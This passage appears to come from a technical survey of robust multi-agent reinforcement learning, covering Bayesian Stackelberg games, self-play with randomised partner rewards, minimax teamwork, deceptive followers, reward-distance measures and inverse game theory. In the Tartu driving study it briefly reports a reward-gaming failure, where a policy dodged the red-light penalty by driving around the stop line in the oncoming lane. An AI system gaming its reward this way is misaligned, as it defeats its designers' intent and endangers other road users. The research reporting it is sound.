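Most of the people a trained policy meets don't want to harm it. A driver who dislikes braking is not looking for the manoeuvre that endangers other cars most, and a taxpayer who values leisure more than the simulation assumed is not trying to empty the treasury. This is the main argument against worst-case training, which prepares the policy for the most harmful goals within some bound, however unlikely they are, and makes it perform somewhat worse with everyone else. A designer can instead train the policy with partners whose goals vary about as much as real people's do, or let the policy work out what each agent wants during play.

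### Bayesian Stackelberg games

In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the follower has one of several *types*, each with its own reward function. The follower knows its type, but the leader knows only the probability p(θ) of each type θ. If b_θ(x₀) is type θ's best response to the commitment x₀, the leader solves

max over x₀ of Σ_θ p(θ) u₀(x₀, b_θ(x₀)).

Sampling other agents' goals replaces the minimum over an uncertainty set with an average. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader can find the best commitment quickly when it faces one known type, but that the problem is NP-hard with many types. Each type has its own best-response regions in the leader's strategy space, so n follower actions and k types can produce up to nᵏ combinations of responses to consider.

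Suppose the column player in Samuelson's game chooses L with probability q, whatever the row player does. T then earns 100q + 50(1 − q) on average, and B earns 99, so T is better only if q is above 0.98. A row player who is 95 percent sure that the column player prefers L should therefore choose B, which is also the choice under a worst-case rule. Maximizing average earnings leads to a different choice from the worst-case rule only when the row player is more than 98 percent sure.

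In the same game, suppose the column player's rewards for L and R are each off by an independent amount, drawn uniformly from −γ to γ and the same in both rows. A row player who guards against the worst reward error switches from T to B at γ = 0.5. Above that value, the column player prefers R with probability (2γ − 1)²/(8γ²). A row player who averages over the errors switches when this probability reaches 2 percent, at γ = 0.625.

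In the matching game, the two approaches can lead to the same commitment. Suppose the follower's preference between X and Y shifts by a random amount drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1. A leader who plays U with probability 0.45 is sure to get Y and earns 3.45. Raising that probability by 0.01 would gain the leader 0.01 but add 10 percentage points to the chance of X, an outcome that lowers the leader's payoff by 2. So the Bayesian leader stays at 0.45, which is also the commitment that protects against every reward error up to 0.05.

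A prior matters more when the harmful goals are possible but very rare, or when the harm they cause is closer in size to the benefit of ignoring them.

### Partners with hidden rewards

Solving a Bayesian game exactly is impractical in a large simulation, but training can approximate the solution by drawing a different partner for each episode. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier methods varied the partners' habits and skill but not their goals. One such method, *fictitious co-play*, trains many pairs of agents separately, collects finished and half-trained agents into a pool, and trains the final policy with random partners from that pool. These partners have all learned from the game's own reward.

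Training with a pool of partners can go wrong in a version of Overcooked where three onions or three tomatoes make a soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Onion soup is quicker, so every partner in the pool learned to cook only that. The final policy had never trained with a partner that used tomatoes, so when its partner started a tomato soup, it added onions and made the soup worthless.

Their method, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each training partner a reward function of its own, which the other agent cannot see. The hidden reward is a weighted sum,

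R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m,

where each φ records an event in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. The designer lists the possible values of each weight, and the algorithm draws from them at random. A partner with a large positive weight on handling tomatoes will go and get them even if onion soup earns more. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw 36 sets of weights. For each, train a partner on the hidden reward together with an agent that pursues the game's reward.
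2. Count how often each event happens when each pair plays. Keep 18 of the partners, repeatedly adding the one whose counts differ most from those of the partners already chosen.
3. Add 18 partners trained on the game's own reward, with a bonus for variety.
4. Train the final policy on the game's reward, with random partners from this pool of 36.

Step 2 is there because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Even when rewards are sampled evenly, some behaviours appear more often than others, and the duplicates take up training time that the policy could have spent with more unusual partners. When Yu and colleagues kept all 36 partners instead of 18, the final policy did markedly worse in two of three kitchens.

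For any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward provably makes it part of an equilibrium. This is a weak guarantee, because a hidden reward of zero for everything is enough to prove it. A partner with nothing to gain has no reason to change its behaviour. Whether the pool includes partners who resemble real people still depends on the designer's list of events and weights.

The tests with scripted partners gave the clearest results. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the new policy scored 278 with a partner that only put tomatoes into pots, while three competing policies scored between 16 and 23. None of the scripted partners was in the training pool, but their preferences concerned onions, tomatoes and dishes, which the event list also covered. The new policy's advantage was small with partners that imitated recorded human play. It scored 300 in one kitchen, where its best competitor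 scored 292, and about the same as the best competitor in two others.

Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, an average of 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the policies by how helpful they were, and they clearly preferred the new one. They then tried to score as many points as possible. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the new policy correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot 1.41 times per game on average, which the others never did. It added a wrong ingredient 0.21 times, compared with about 0.4 for the others. The new policy therefore did much better with unusual partners, and with ordinary ones, who preferred onions, it scored 340, close to the best competitor's 344 and above the worst one's 325.

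Its largest gain in points was in a kitchen with three pots, where it averaged 383 and the other policies averaged between 317 and 324. The other policies tended to ignore the middle pot. The volunteers were trying to score points at this stage, so the gain probably came from training with more varied partners rather than from a better understanding of unusual goals.

### Driving among agents with random goals

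Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used random rewards on a much larger scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a map and asks each to reach a series of destinations. At the start of an episode, every agent draws its own reward weights and preferences, including these:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
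| Penalty for a collision, before an addition for speed | 0 to 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Penalty for crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration, braking or steering | 0 to 0.1 |
| Preferred position relative to the lane's centre | −0.5 to 0.5 metres |
| How close it must get to a destination | 2 to 12 metres |

A single neural network controls all the agents. It receives the reward weights of the agent it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to learn to drive among agents whose goals it cannot observe. Some drive cautiously, some run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. After training, the designer chooses the reward weights for the car that will use the policy. Training therefore produces both the policy for this car, the principal, and the varied population around it.

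The researchers also had up to 5 percent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, this cost under $8,000. The policy then beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them or on any human data. It averaged 94.7 on three sets of CARLA routes, compared with the previous best of 88.3. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, compared with 92.2. On Waymax, it scored 99.2, compared with 94.3, by a measure the researchers defined.

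These benchmarks provide only indirect evidence about other people's goals, because most of the other vehicles follow simple programmed rules, even where their starting positions or routes come from recordings of real traffic. In a separate test among copies of itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, but the researchers had set every car's reward weights to favour safety, so the test shows how well careful drivers interact with each other.

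*CaRL* (2025) used a simpler method than Gigaflow and did almost as well on the nuPlan benchmark. It trained a driving policy on a single main reward instead of a range of reward weights, and scored 93.1 with a thousandth of the data. Total compute was similar because Gigaflow simulates traffic faster. A policy therefore doesn't need to train with random goals to score well in rule-following traffic. *CaRL* still describes self-play as a promising way to prepare a policy for varied traffic, and newer simulators still use random weights. *Pictura* (2026), for example, uses them for cars that perceive the road through images.

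*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes an attempt to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The best Tartu policy scored 30 on the standard CARLA routes, where Gigaflow's scored 93. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had not been trained on any CARLA map. Some of the failures came from the Tartu reward function. For example, the policy avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

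The random weights did produce varied drivers. Collision weights ranged from 0 to 1, and pairs in which both vehicles had weights below 0.1 made up 1 percent of all pairs but 8 percent of collisions. The penalty for leaving the road had much less effect, since vehicles with any weight above 0.25, three quarters of the sampled range, kept to the road equally well. Yu and colleagues' filter deals with this kind of duplication.

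### Goals missing from the sample

A policy can learn to handle only the goals it meets in training, and a small sample may miss an important one. Suppose 5 percent of column players in Samuelson's game prefer R. The row player should choose B, since T averages only 97.5. But a pool of ten randomly drawn partners has a 60 percent chance of containing no one who prefers R, and a pool of 36 has a 16 percent chance. A policy trained with such a pool will choose T.

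A larger sample does not help if the designer left something out of the reward function. Sisask and colleagues' agents had no reward for giving way at a stop line. In 63 test scenes, two copies of the policy met at a junction where only the side road had a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The agents had developed their own way of deciding who goes first, and it worked because they all shared it. A human driver on either road would expect the car on the side road to give way.

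*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. It adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely under a model trained on human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a small set of human demonstrations to keep the policy close to human driving. With 100 training maps, half an hour of demonstrations cut at-fault collisions with rule-following traffic from 29 percent of test scenes to 17 percent. Three hours of demonstrations helped less, and a policy trained on 1,000 maps without demonstrations had at-fault collisions in 6 percent of scenes. Varied roads therefore mattered more than human data for avoiding collisions in that traffic, but tests with rule-following cars don't measure whether a policy has learned people's conventions. Recordings can also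 help a designer infer, before training, which rewards are plausible.

### The worst mixture of sampled partners

Even a good pool of partners leaves open how often to train with each. Yu and colleagues chose partners at random, which amounts to assuming that all of them are equally common. In Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, the training algorithm chooses the proportions that are worst for the policy. *Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. If β gives the probability of each partner, the objective is

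max over x₀ of [ min over β of Σ_j β(j) u₀(x₀, j) ].

For a fixed policy, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the partner with whom the policy earns least, so the method maximises the worst payoff over the pool. It is a compromise between the two approaches because the designer chooses plausible partners but does not have to say how common they are. In Villin and colleagues' cooking experiments, the partners differ in how much they care about others' rewards and how strongly they dislike losses, but none is trying to hurt the principal.

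During training, the algorithm alternates between slightly raising the probability of partners with whom the policy earns little reward and slightly improving the policy against the new mixture of partners. In the cooking experiments, it also picks a partner at random 5 percent of the time so that its estimates of the policy's performance with each partner stay current.

Villin and colleagues first tested this on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each earn 4 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Training on the worst mixture of nine partners gave a policy that earned at least 3 in total with every partner and 7.69 on average, while training on an even mixture gave a minimum of 2 and an average of 8.54. The policy trained on the worst mixture mostly defected, since defecting guarantees at least 1 per round.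 It had trained almost entirely against a partner who always defects, so it never learned what to do with one who cooperates. Depending on the partner, it fell up to 9 points short of the best possible total, compared with up to 5 for the policy trained on the even mixture.

The results were more favourable in a version of Overcooked with ten training partners:

| Training mixture | Average with new partners | Lowest with new partners |
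|---|---|---|
| Worst for the policy's payoff | 196 | 66 |
| Worst for the policy's regret | 172 | 65 |
| Even | 151 | 34 |

Part of this advantage must have come from faster learning. The worst-mixture policy also averaged 267 over the original ten partners, against 210 for the policy trained on an even mixture. Even-mixture training directly maximises that average, so it should score higher if it runs long enough. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture acts as a curriculum.

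They also offer a guarantee for partners outside the pool. Suppose that, in every situation, a new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total. The worst-case payoff then falls by at most εMT(T + 1)/2, where T is the number of steps and M is the largest reward in one step. (They print T² instead of T(T + 1), which makes the bound too small for a one-step game.) The bound is very loose: their test partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma were within ε = 0.5 of a training partner, and for them it allows a drop of 15, the most anyone can earn in the whole game.

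The guarantee also depends on how closely the training partner's behaviour matches the real partner's, not on how similar their goals are. In Samuelson's game, a reward error of 0.51 is enough to reverse the column player's choice, so a training partner with almost the same goals as the real one may provide no protection.

### Working out goals during play

If the principal meets the same agent repeatedly, it can learn about that agent's goals from its actions. It starts with a probability for each type and updates them by Bayes' rule. After the agent takes action a,

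new p(θ) = p(θ) P(a | θ) / Σ_θ′ p(θ′) P(a | θ′),

where P(a | θ) is the probability that type θ would take that action.

Suppose the column player in Samuelson's game is one of two types. The expected type chooses L 99 percent of the time, and the other type chooses L 10 percent of the time. The row player starts out 80 percent sure that it faces the expected type, and it plays the safe action, B, while it watches what the column player does.

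| Column player's choices so far | Probability of the expected type | Probability that the next choice is L | Expected payoff from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.812 | 90.6 |
| L | 0.975 | 0.968 | 98.4 |
| L, L | 0.997 | 0.988 | 99.4 |
| L, L, R | 0.813 | 0.824 | 91.2 |

After two choices of L, the row player is confident enough to switch to T. It switches back to B after a single R, because the expected type almost never chooses R. A worst-case policy would have played B throughout, so learning adds a small gain when the other agent has the expected goals.

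Programs can already recognise known kinds of teammates in large settings. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes an earlier agent that identified its teammates by comparing their behaviour with a database of known behaviours. It generally did better than agents that copied their teammates. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a neural network to recognise which known team an agent has joined and what task the team is doing. The network needs only partial observations of the environment, without direct observations of teammates' actions, and it worked in environments with up to nearly a million states.

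Both methods recognise teammates from a list, and Bayes' rule has the same limitation. It divides all the probability among the listed types, so an agent of an unlisted type will look like whichever listed type fits best. In the example above, the row player assumed that the column player's choice did not depend on its own. A column player who answers B with L but T with R would pass the test, and the row player would then lose 49 points.

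To rule that out, the row player has to try T, which risks a large loss. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the column player always answers T with L, and a 20 percent chance that it always answers with R. Compared with B, trying T once gains 1 point or loses 49, an average loss of 9. If the answer is L, the row player can keep playing T and gain 1 point in every later round. Before the trial, that is an expected gain of 0.8 points per later round, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least 12 more rounds will follow. Two drivers who meet once at a junction have no later rounds, so their policies have to rely on what they learned in training.

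Training with varied partners can make recognition much faster. Yu and colleagues' final policy uses its partner's actions so far in the episode, so it may change plan after the partner makes only a few trips to the tomatoes. It doesn't need a list of types or an explicit probability for each, but it still depends on having trained with similar partners.

### Followers who hide their goals

A follower who knows that the leader is learning may act as if it had different goals. In the matching game, if the follower responds honestly, the leader learns to play U half of the time, and the follower answers Y and earns 0.5. If the follower instead answers X to everything while the leader is learning, the leader concludes that the follower always prefers X and commits to U, which gives it a higher payoff than D against X. The follower then matches every time and earns 1, while the leader's payoff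 falls from 3.5 to 2.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, study this kind of deception in general. They give an example in which the follower's gain can be arbitrarily large. With one choice of numbers, its payoffs are as follows, the leader's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

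The leader wants to play Up as often as possible without making the follower choose Right. An honest follower accepts Up 90 percent of the time, which gives the leader 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower acts as if Right were worth 0.99 to it, the leader can play Up only 1 percent of the time. The leader then earns 0.01 and the follower 0.99.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower that knows the leader's payoffs can always compute, in polynomial time, the best payoffs to imitate when deceiving the leader, up to an arbitrarily small loss. This holds even if the follower wants the leader to have only one optimal commitment, so that the outcome doesn't depend on how the leader breaks ties.

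When the leader learns from the follower's responses, the follower can steer it only to outcomes where the leader earns at least its security payoff. Otherwise the leader would do better by committing to its security strategy, whatever it believed about the follower. The deceived leader in the matching game earns exactly its security payoff of 2. In Samuelson's game the security payoff is 99, so deception could lower the row player's payoff by at most one point, and the column player would gain nothing because it already earns 100.

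Whether a designer should worry about followers misleading the policy depends on who the followers are. One driver among millions cannot noticeably change what a company's policy learns, and so has little reason to accept worse trips to mislead it. A large firm that bids against the same program every day may be able to recover the cost of a few weeks of misleading bids.

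## Which errors in the assumed rewards are realistic

A designer who wants a robust policy has to decide in advance how real agents might differ from the simulated ones. The uncertainty set needs to include the real agents that would make the policy fail, but adding agents unlike any real one lowers the policy's reward without providing useful protection.

There are four common ways to describe the set. The table compares them in Samuelson's game, where the row player loses 50 points if the column player answers T with R.

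| Set | Rewards it contains | When R can be a best response to T |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | All rewards within γ of the nominal one | From γ = 0.5 |
| Parametric family | Rewards given by a formula with an unknown number in it, such as risk aversion | Never, if only risk aversion is unknown |
| Hostility | The agent's own reward minus Q times the principal's | From Q = 0.02 |
| Observed behaviour | All rewards that explain the agent's past choices | Always, if the column player has only ever responded to B |

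The ball is the simplest, because the designer only has to choose γ. But γ measures how much two reward functions differ, which may have little to do with how differently the agents behave. Suppose the payoffs are coins, and economists' *isoelastic utility* gives the value of x coins:

(x^(1−k) − 1) / (1 − k),

where k is the player's risk aversion. If the designer assumes k = 0, 100 coins are worth 99 to the column player. If k is really 0.23, they are worth only 43.7. The reward error is then 55, more than a hundred times the threshold of 0.5, yet the column player still chooses L because 100 coins are better than 99.

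### Differences that do not affect behaviour

An agent's best responses in a one-shot game don't change if its payoffs are all multiplied by a positive number, or if it receives an extra amount that depends only on what the others do. For example, if the column player gets 30 extra points whenever the row player chooses T, it gets them whether it plays L or R, so its choice stays the same. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) shows that both changes preserve every Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. They also preserve near-equilibria, as long as the allowed gain from deviating is multiplied by the same number as the payoffs.

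A ball counts these harmless changes as errors. Doubling the column player's payoffs and then adding the 30 extra points gives a reward error of 130, although the player's behaviour does not change.

The designer can remove them before measuring the error. Let s be a positive number and b(a₋ᵢ) any amount that depends only on the others' actions. Choose them to make the largest difference between s·ũᵢ + b and the nominal reward uᵢ as small as possible, and call that difference γ′. The argument that turns a reward error into a slack still works with γ′, so the slack becomes

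ε = 2γ′ + sδ,

where δ is the regret that the agent tolerates under its true reward. In the doubled game, s = 1/2 and b = −15 after T remove the error completely, so γ′ = 0.

Even without rescaling, the offsets are easy to find by comparing the reward errors across the agent's own actions while holding the others' actions fixed. For each combination of the others' actions, the *spread* is the difference between the largest and smallest of these errors, and 2γ′ is at most the largest spread.

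In a Markov game, an amount that depends only on the others' actions may matter, because an agent can influence what the others do later. A driver who enjoys it when others give way will not change a single simultaneous choice, but over a whole journey may learn to drive aggressively so that they give way more often. The harmless additions in these games have a different form. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that an agent's equilibrium behaviour is unaffected by a bonus of

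βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Φ assigns a number to each state and is zero at the end of an episode, and β is the discount on the next step's reward. Over an episode, all the terms cancel except −Φ at the starting state, which the agent cannot change. They also prove that for any bonus on state changes without this form, there is some game in which it changes the equilibrium.

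If a bonus of this form is at most 1 per step over 1,000 steps, a designer who adds up errors step by step would get a bound of 1,000 on the total error, but the correct slack is zero.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers who train agents on learned reward functions also need to know whether a learned reward is close to the intended one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that ordinary distance can be misleading. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive number moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward function is close to its negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

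An earlier measure, EPIC, removes bonuses of the form above from both reward functions and then calculates how strongly the results correlate. STARC also takes into account which states can follow which. It replaces each reward with

the average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + βV(s′)],

where V is the expected future reward from a state under some fixed policy. It then rescales both results to a standard size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on how much an agent can lose, under one reward, by optimising the other. EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of the loss.

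STARC has two drawbacks for the designer. The distance depends on how the environment responds to the agent, and the principal's policy is part of that environment, so the distance can change during training. STARC also bounds the loss to the agent, whereas the designer cares about the loss to the principal.

Marris and colleagues apply the same idea to one-shot games. For each of two payoff functions, they subtract an agent's average payoff over its own actions and rescale, then measure the angle between the results. Suppose an error in Samuelson's game lowers L and raises R in both rows. The angle then changes only if the error changes which action is better. With an error of 0.49, L is still better and the angle is zero. With an error of 0.51, R is better and the angle is 180 degrees, the largest possible.

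It stops doing so if the column player gets a third action that is always worth 0. The third action is so much worse than the others that it dominates the comparison, so the same error of 0.51 produces an angle of only half a degree, even though the column player still switches from L to R. A designer can use these measures to discard harmless differences, but still has to compare the remaining differences with the margin between the best actions.

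### From a parameter to a radius

In the tax simulation of Zhao and colleagues, the simulated taxpayers have isoelastic utility with k = 0.23, minus the cost of their labour. The researchers also tested tax policies on taxpayers with other values of k. These are small changes to one number, but they change the value of income a great deal:

| Income after tax | k = 0.11 | k = 0.23 (nominal) | k = 0.27 |
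|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.6 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 264 | 211 |

If k may be as high as 0.27, a ball that contains this taxpayer needs a radius of 5.6 at an income of 100 and 53 at an income of 1,000. For k = 0.11, the required radii are 23 and 261. A designer therefore cannot convert uncertainty about k into a radius without knowing how much people will earn.

The ball also includes much stranger taxpayers. A radius of 5.6 allows the value of an income of 100 to fall to 38.1 while the value of an income of 70 rises from 32.9 to 38.5. A taxpayer with these values would rather have 70 than 100 for the same amount of work, a preference that no value of k produces.

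The slack can be smaller if it ignores the part of the error that changes every value equally, since that part doesn't affect choices. Suppose that, whatever the others do, a taxpayer's own choices can only move its income between 60 and 100. Changing k from 0.23 to 0.27 lowers the value of 100 by 5.6 and the value of 60 by 3.2. These changes differ by about 2.3, so a slack of 2.3 is enough instead of 11.2. The smaller slack still allows for a taxpayer who prefers 94 to 100, but no longer for one who prefers 70 to 100.

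The parametric family contains none of these people, and the designer can search it by varying a single number, k. But the formula may be wrong. No value of k describes a taxpayer who works less because a neighbour does, or who refuses to pay a tax that seems unfair.

### Hostility to the principal

Zhao and colleagues also tested principals against agents who maximise

uᵢ − Q·u₀,

their own reward minus Q times the principal's. An agent with Q = 1 will give up one point to cost the principal one point. The researchers used Q = 0.25 and Q = 1.

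These agents make the same choices as the adversaries in their training method, with Q = 1/λ, except that the designer fixes Q instead of letting the algorithm adjust λ.

In Samuelson's game, the column player answers T with R once Q exceeds 0.02, which corresponds to a multiplier below 50. At Q = 0.02, the largest difference between the column player's reward and the nominal one is 2. Part of that difference depends only on the row player's action, and removing that part leaves an error of 0.5, which equals the threshold for the ball.

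Hostility is a realistic assumption for a rival firm that gains customers when the principal loses them. It is less realistic for taxpayers, and it is wrong in cooperative games.

### Adversaries that sabotage themselves

In a cooperative game, all the players receive the same reward, so an adversary that wants the principal to do badly can simply refuse to do its part. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*. A game with these shared payoffs shows the problem:

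| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary in the column role always chooses E, which gives both players −1 whatever the row player does. No row policy does better than any other, so the row player can learn nothing from this adversary.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner might play. E is never a best response, so the constraint excludes it. If the row player plays A, the adversary can still choose D, which would be right for a partner who plays B. The row player does best by playing A and B equally often, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

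Their algorithm, *rational policy gradient*, enforces the constraint with an extra agent called a *manipulator*. The adversary only ever learns to increase its own reward, but it learns by playing with the manipulator, which tries to teach it habits that will hurt the principal. Each round of training works like this:

1. Copy the adversary. Let the copy play with the manipulator and take one or more learning steps that increase its own reward.
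2. Let the updated copy play with the principal, and record the principal's reward.
3. Calculate how a small change in the manipulator's policy would have changed what the copy learned, and therefore the principal's reward. Adjust the manipulator to lower that reward.
4. Let the original adversary take an ordinary learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

The adversary also trains with the principal a small part of the time. Otherwise, the manipulator could succeed just by leaving the adversary unprepared for situations the principal creates. Too much of this training removes the manipulator's influence.

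### What the rational adversaries found

The clearest result comes from the smallest kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A policy trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with one of them, but the algorithm found a rational partner with whom the policy scored only 4.6. The policy had learned to expect both cooks to move around each other clockwise, and this partner moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise is sensible when the other cook does the same, so a designer would want to know that the policy fails with such a partner.

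The researchers also used the method to train varied partners. An existing technique, *adversarial diversity*, looks for pairs of agents that do well together but badly with members of other pairs. In the same kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The second score was low because the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser to block unfamiliar partners, so it was not evidence of great variety. CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent such sabotage, scored 220 and 2. With the rationality constraint, the agents scored 240 in both cases, which suggests that this kitchen allows little real variety.

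Another experiment used a grid game in which two agents collect red or green coins and earn a reward when they meet with matching colours. The agents could not see each other's positions. Lauffer and colleagues trained several policies and then searched for harmful partners in three ways:

| How the policy was trained | Reward in training | Any harmful partner | Rational partner, lowest reward | Rational partner, largest regret |
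|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against rational partners that lower its reward | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational partners that raise its regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted search produced partners that collected no coins, which reduced every policy's reward to zero, so it could not distinguish good policies from bad ones. The last column gives results from a search for partners with whom the tested policy does badly but a different policy would do well. This search found a serious weakness in the first policy and only small ones in the other two. The search for the lowest reward missed the first policy's weakness almost entirely, even though its options included an equally harmful rational partner.

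Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm converges to rational adversaries. Adding manipulators to adversarial diversity also made training take about three times as long.

The constraint as written is also weaker than it seems. In the coin game, if a partner never collects a coin, nothing the other agent does earns a reward. Every policy is then a best response, including collecting no coins, so the constraint still allows the sabotage it is meant to prevent. The adversary's extra training with the principal probably prevents this sabotage in practice, because collecting coins then earns a reward. A stricter constraint would require a best response to a partner who takes every action at least occasionally.

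### Wrong beliefs and wrong rewards

The rationality constraint fixes the other agent's reward and varies that agent's beliefs about its partner. Under a reward ball, the other agent knows its partner's policy, but its reward may differ from the nominal one.

Each can miss the danger that the other covers. The rationality constraint excludes R from Samuelson's game, so a row player trained with rational adversaries will choose the fragile action, T. In the cooperative game above, a ball of radius 0.4 leads the row player to choose A, because a partner who knows this will answer C. If the partner expects B instead, it will choose D, and both players will get nothing.

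A designer who is unsure about both could admit any action that is within 2γ of a best response to some partner. This rule correctly admits R in Samuelson's game at γ = 0.5. In the cooperative game, it always admits D, and it admits E only once γ reaches 0.75.

The set can also be much narrower. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, assume that every agent plans as if the others were following a simple default policy, such as standing still, and carries out an optimal plan for a known reward. They then ask what fraction of its expected reward each agent keeps when all of them act at once, and restrict what agents may do in order to raise that fraction. In one example, two agents at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid have to swap places and may collide. If a rule allows only clockwise moves, both arrive safely.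 But the guarantee on the fraction kept covers only optimal behaviour under the assumed rewards, so it does not cover an agent whose reward is slightly different.

### Rewards that explain observed behaviour

All the sets so far depend on the designer's judgement about what people might want. Zhao and colleagues suggest using historical data instead. The study of how to infer players' rewards from their actions is called *inverse game theory*.

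The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for every outcome explains any behaviour, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, avoid choosing a single reward. They assume that a player's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights. They look for predicted behaviour that has no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are, and choose the most random prediction that meets this condition.

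They tested the method on a simulated game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, giving over 16,000 possible outcomes. With only 16 observations, its predictions were close to the best it ever achieved. Counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to do better. When the method predicted what would happen after the city built a new road, its error was 3.1, compared with 4.2 for a standard statistical model, about 6.8 for random guessing and about 2.7 for perfect knowledge of the drivers' behaviour. The test suited the method because the simulated drivers' rewards had exactly the form it assumes.

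A designer training for robustness could choose the prediction that is worst for the principal instead of the most random one. More recent work keeps the weighted-sum form but fits a specific set of weights. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) applies this approach to traffic simulation, and *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) allows for players who are only approximately in equilibrium.

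Another option is to keep every reward that fits. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani et al., 2026) shows that this is impossible in general if the analyst assumes that play is an exact equilibrium. Suppose the column player in Samuelson's game has answered T with L a thousand times. L must be worth at least as much to it as R if it always answers this way, but the two must be worth the same if it chooses R even once in a million rounds. A thousand rounds cannot distinguish these cases, yet they allow very different sets of rewards.

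Allowing some slack solves this. If an action loses the player m points and the player chooses it once in a million rounds, it adds only m/1,000,000 to the player's regret, so a small slack permits large values of m. Barbara and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the slack, so reducing the slack to a tenth requires about ten times as many observations.

Mistakes can even help the analyst infer rewards. If the column player makes logit mistakes with a noise level of 0.2 and chooses R 0.7 percent of the time, L must be worth about 1 point more than R. At a noise level of 0.4, the same frequency implies a difference of about 2 points, so the analyst has to know the noise level. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) applies this approach to Markov games and still finds that several rewards may fit, in which case it returns all of them.

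### Behaviour under a policy nobody has tried

Past behaviour is weak evidence of rewards mainly because it was a response to past policies. A column player who has only ever faced B may still answer T with R. Mixing the two actions only partly solves this. If the row player tosses a coin to choose between them and the column player answers with L, L must be better on average, but it could be 3 points better against B and 1 point worse against T. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that single-agent methods can recover only an action's average reward over what the other player does.

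A set built from observed choices alone is therefore widest for the policies that training is most likely to find. The designer can narrow it by combining the data with one of the other sets. Suppose a taxpayer earning 100 has isoelastic utility with an unknown k, so one more coin is worth about 100^(−k). If this taxpayer accepts extra work that costs 0.30 in effort per coin but refuses work that costs 0.40, k must be between 0.20 and 0.26. For incomes between 60 and 100, the nominal k of 0.23 then needs a slack of only about 2. These two choices are enough to set the radius, provided the utility formula is right and the taxpayer did not make a mistake.

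The principal can also run experiments. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal offers payments and sends signals to agents who are still learning to play, and infers their rewards from their reactions. In Samuelson's game, the row player could play T and offer the column player a small payment for choosing R. Under the nominal rewards, the column player will switch when the payment reaches 1. If it switches at 0.3, its true margin is 0.3, and the row player knows that T is only just safe. However, the row player loses 50 points each time the column player takes the offer.

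### Measuring regret as well as rewards

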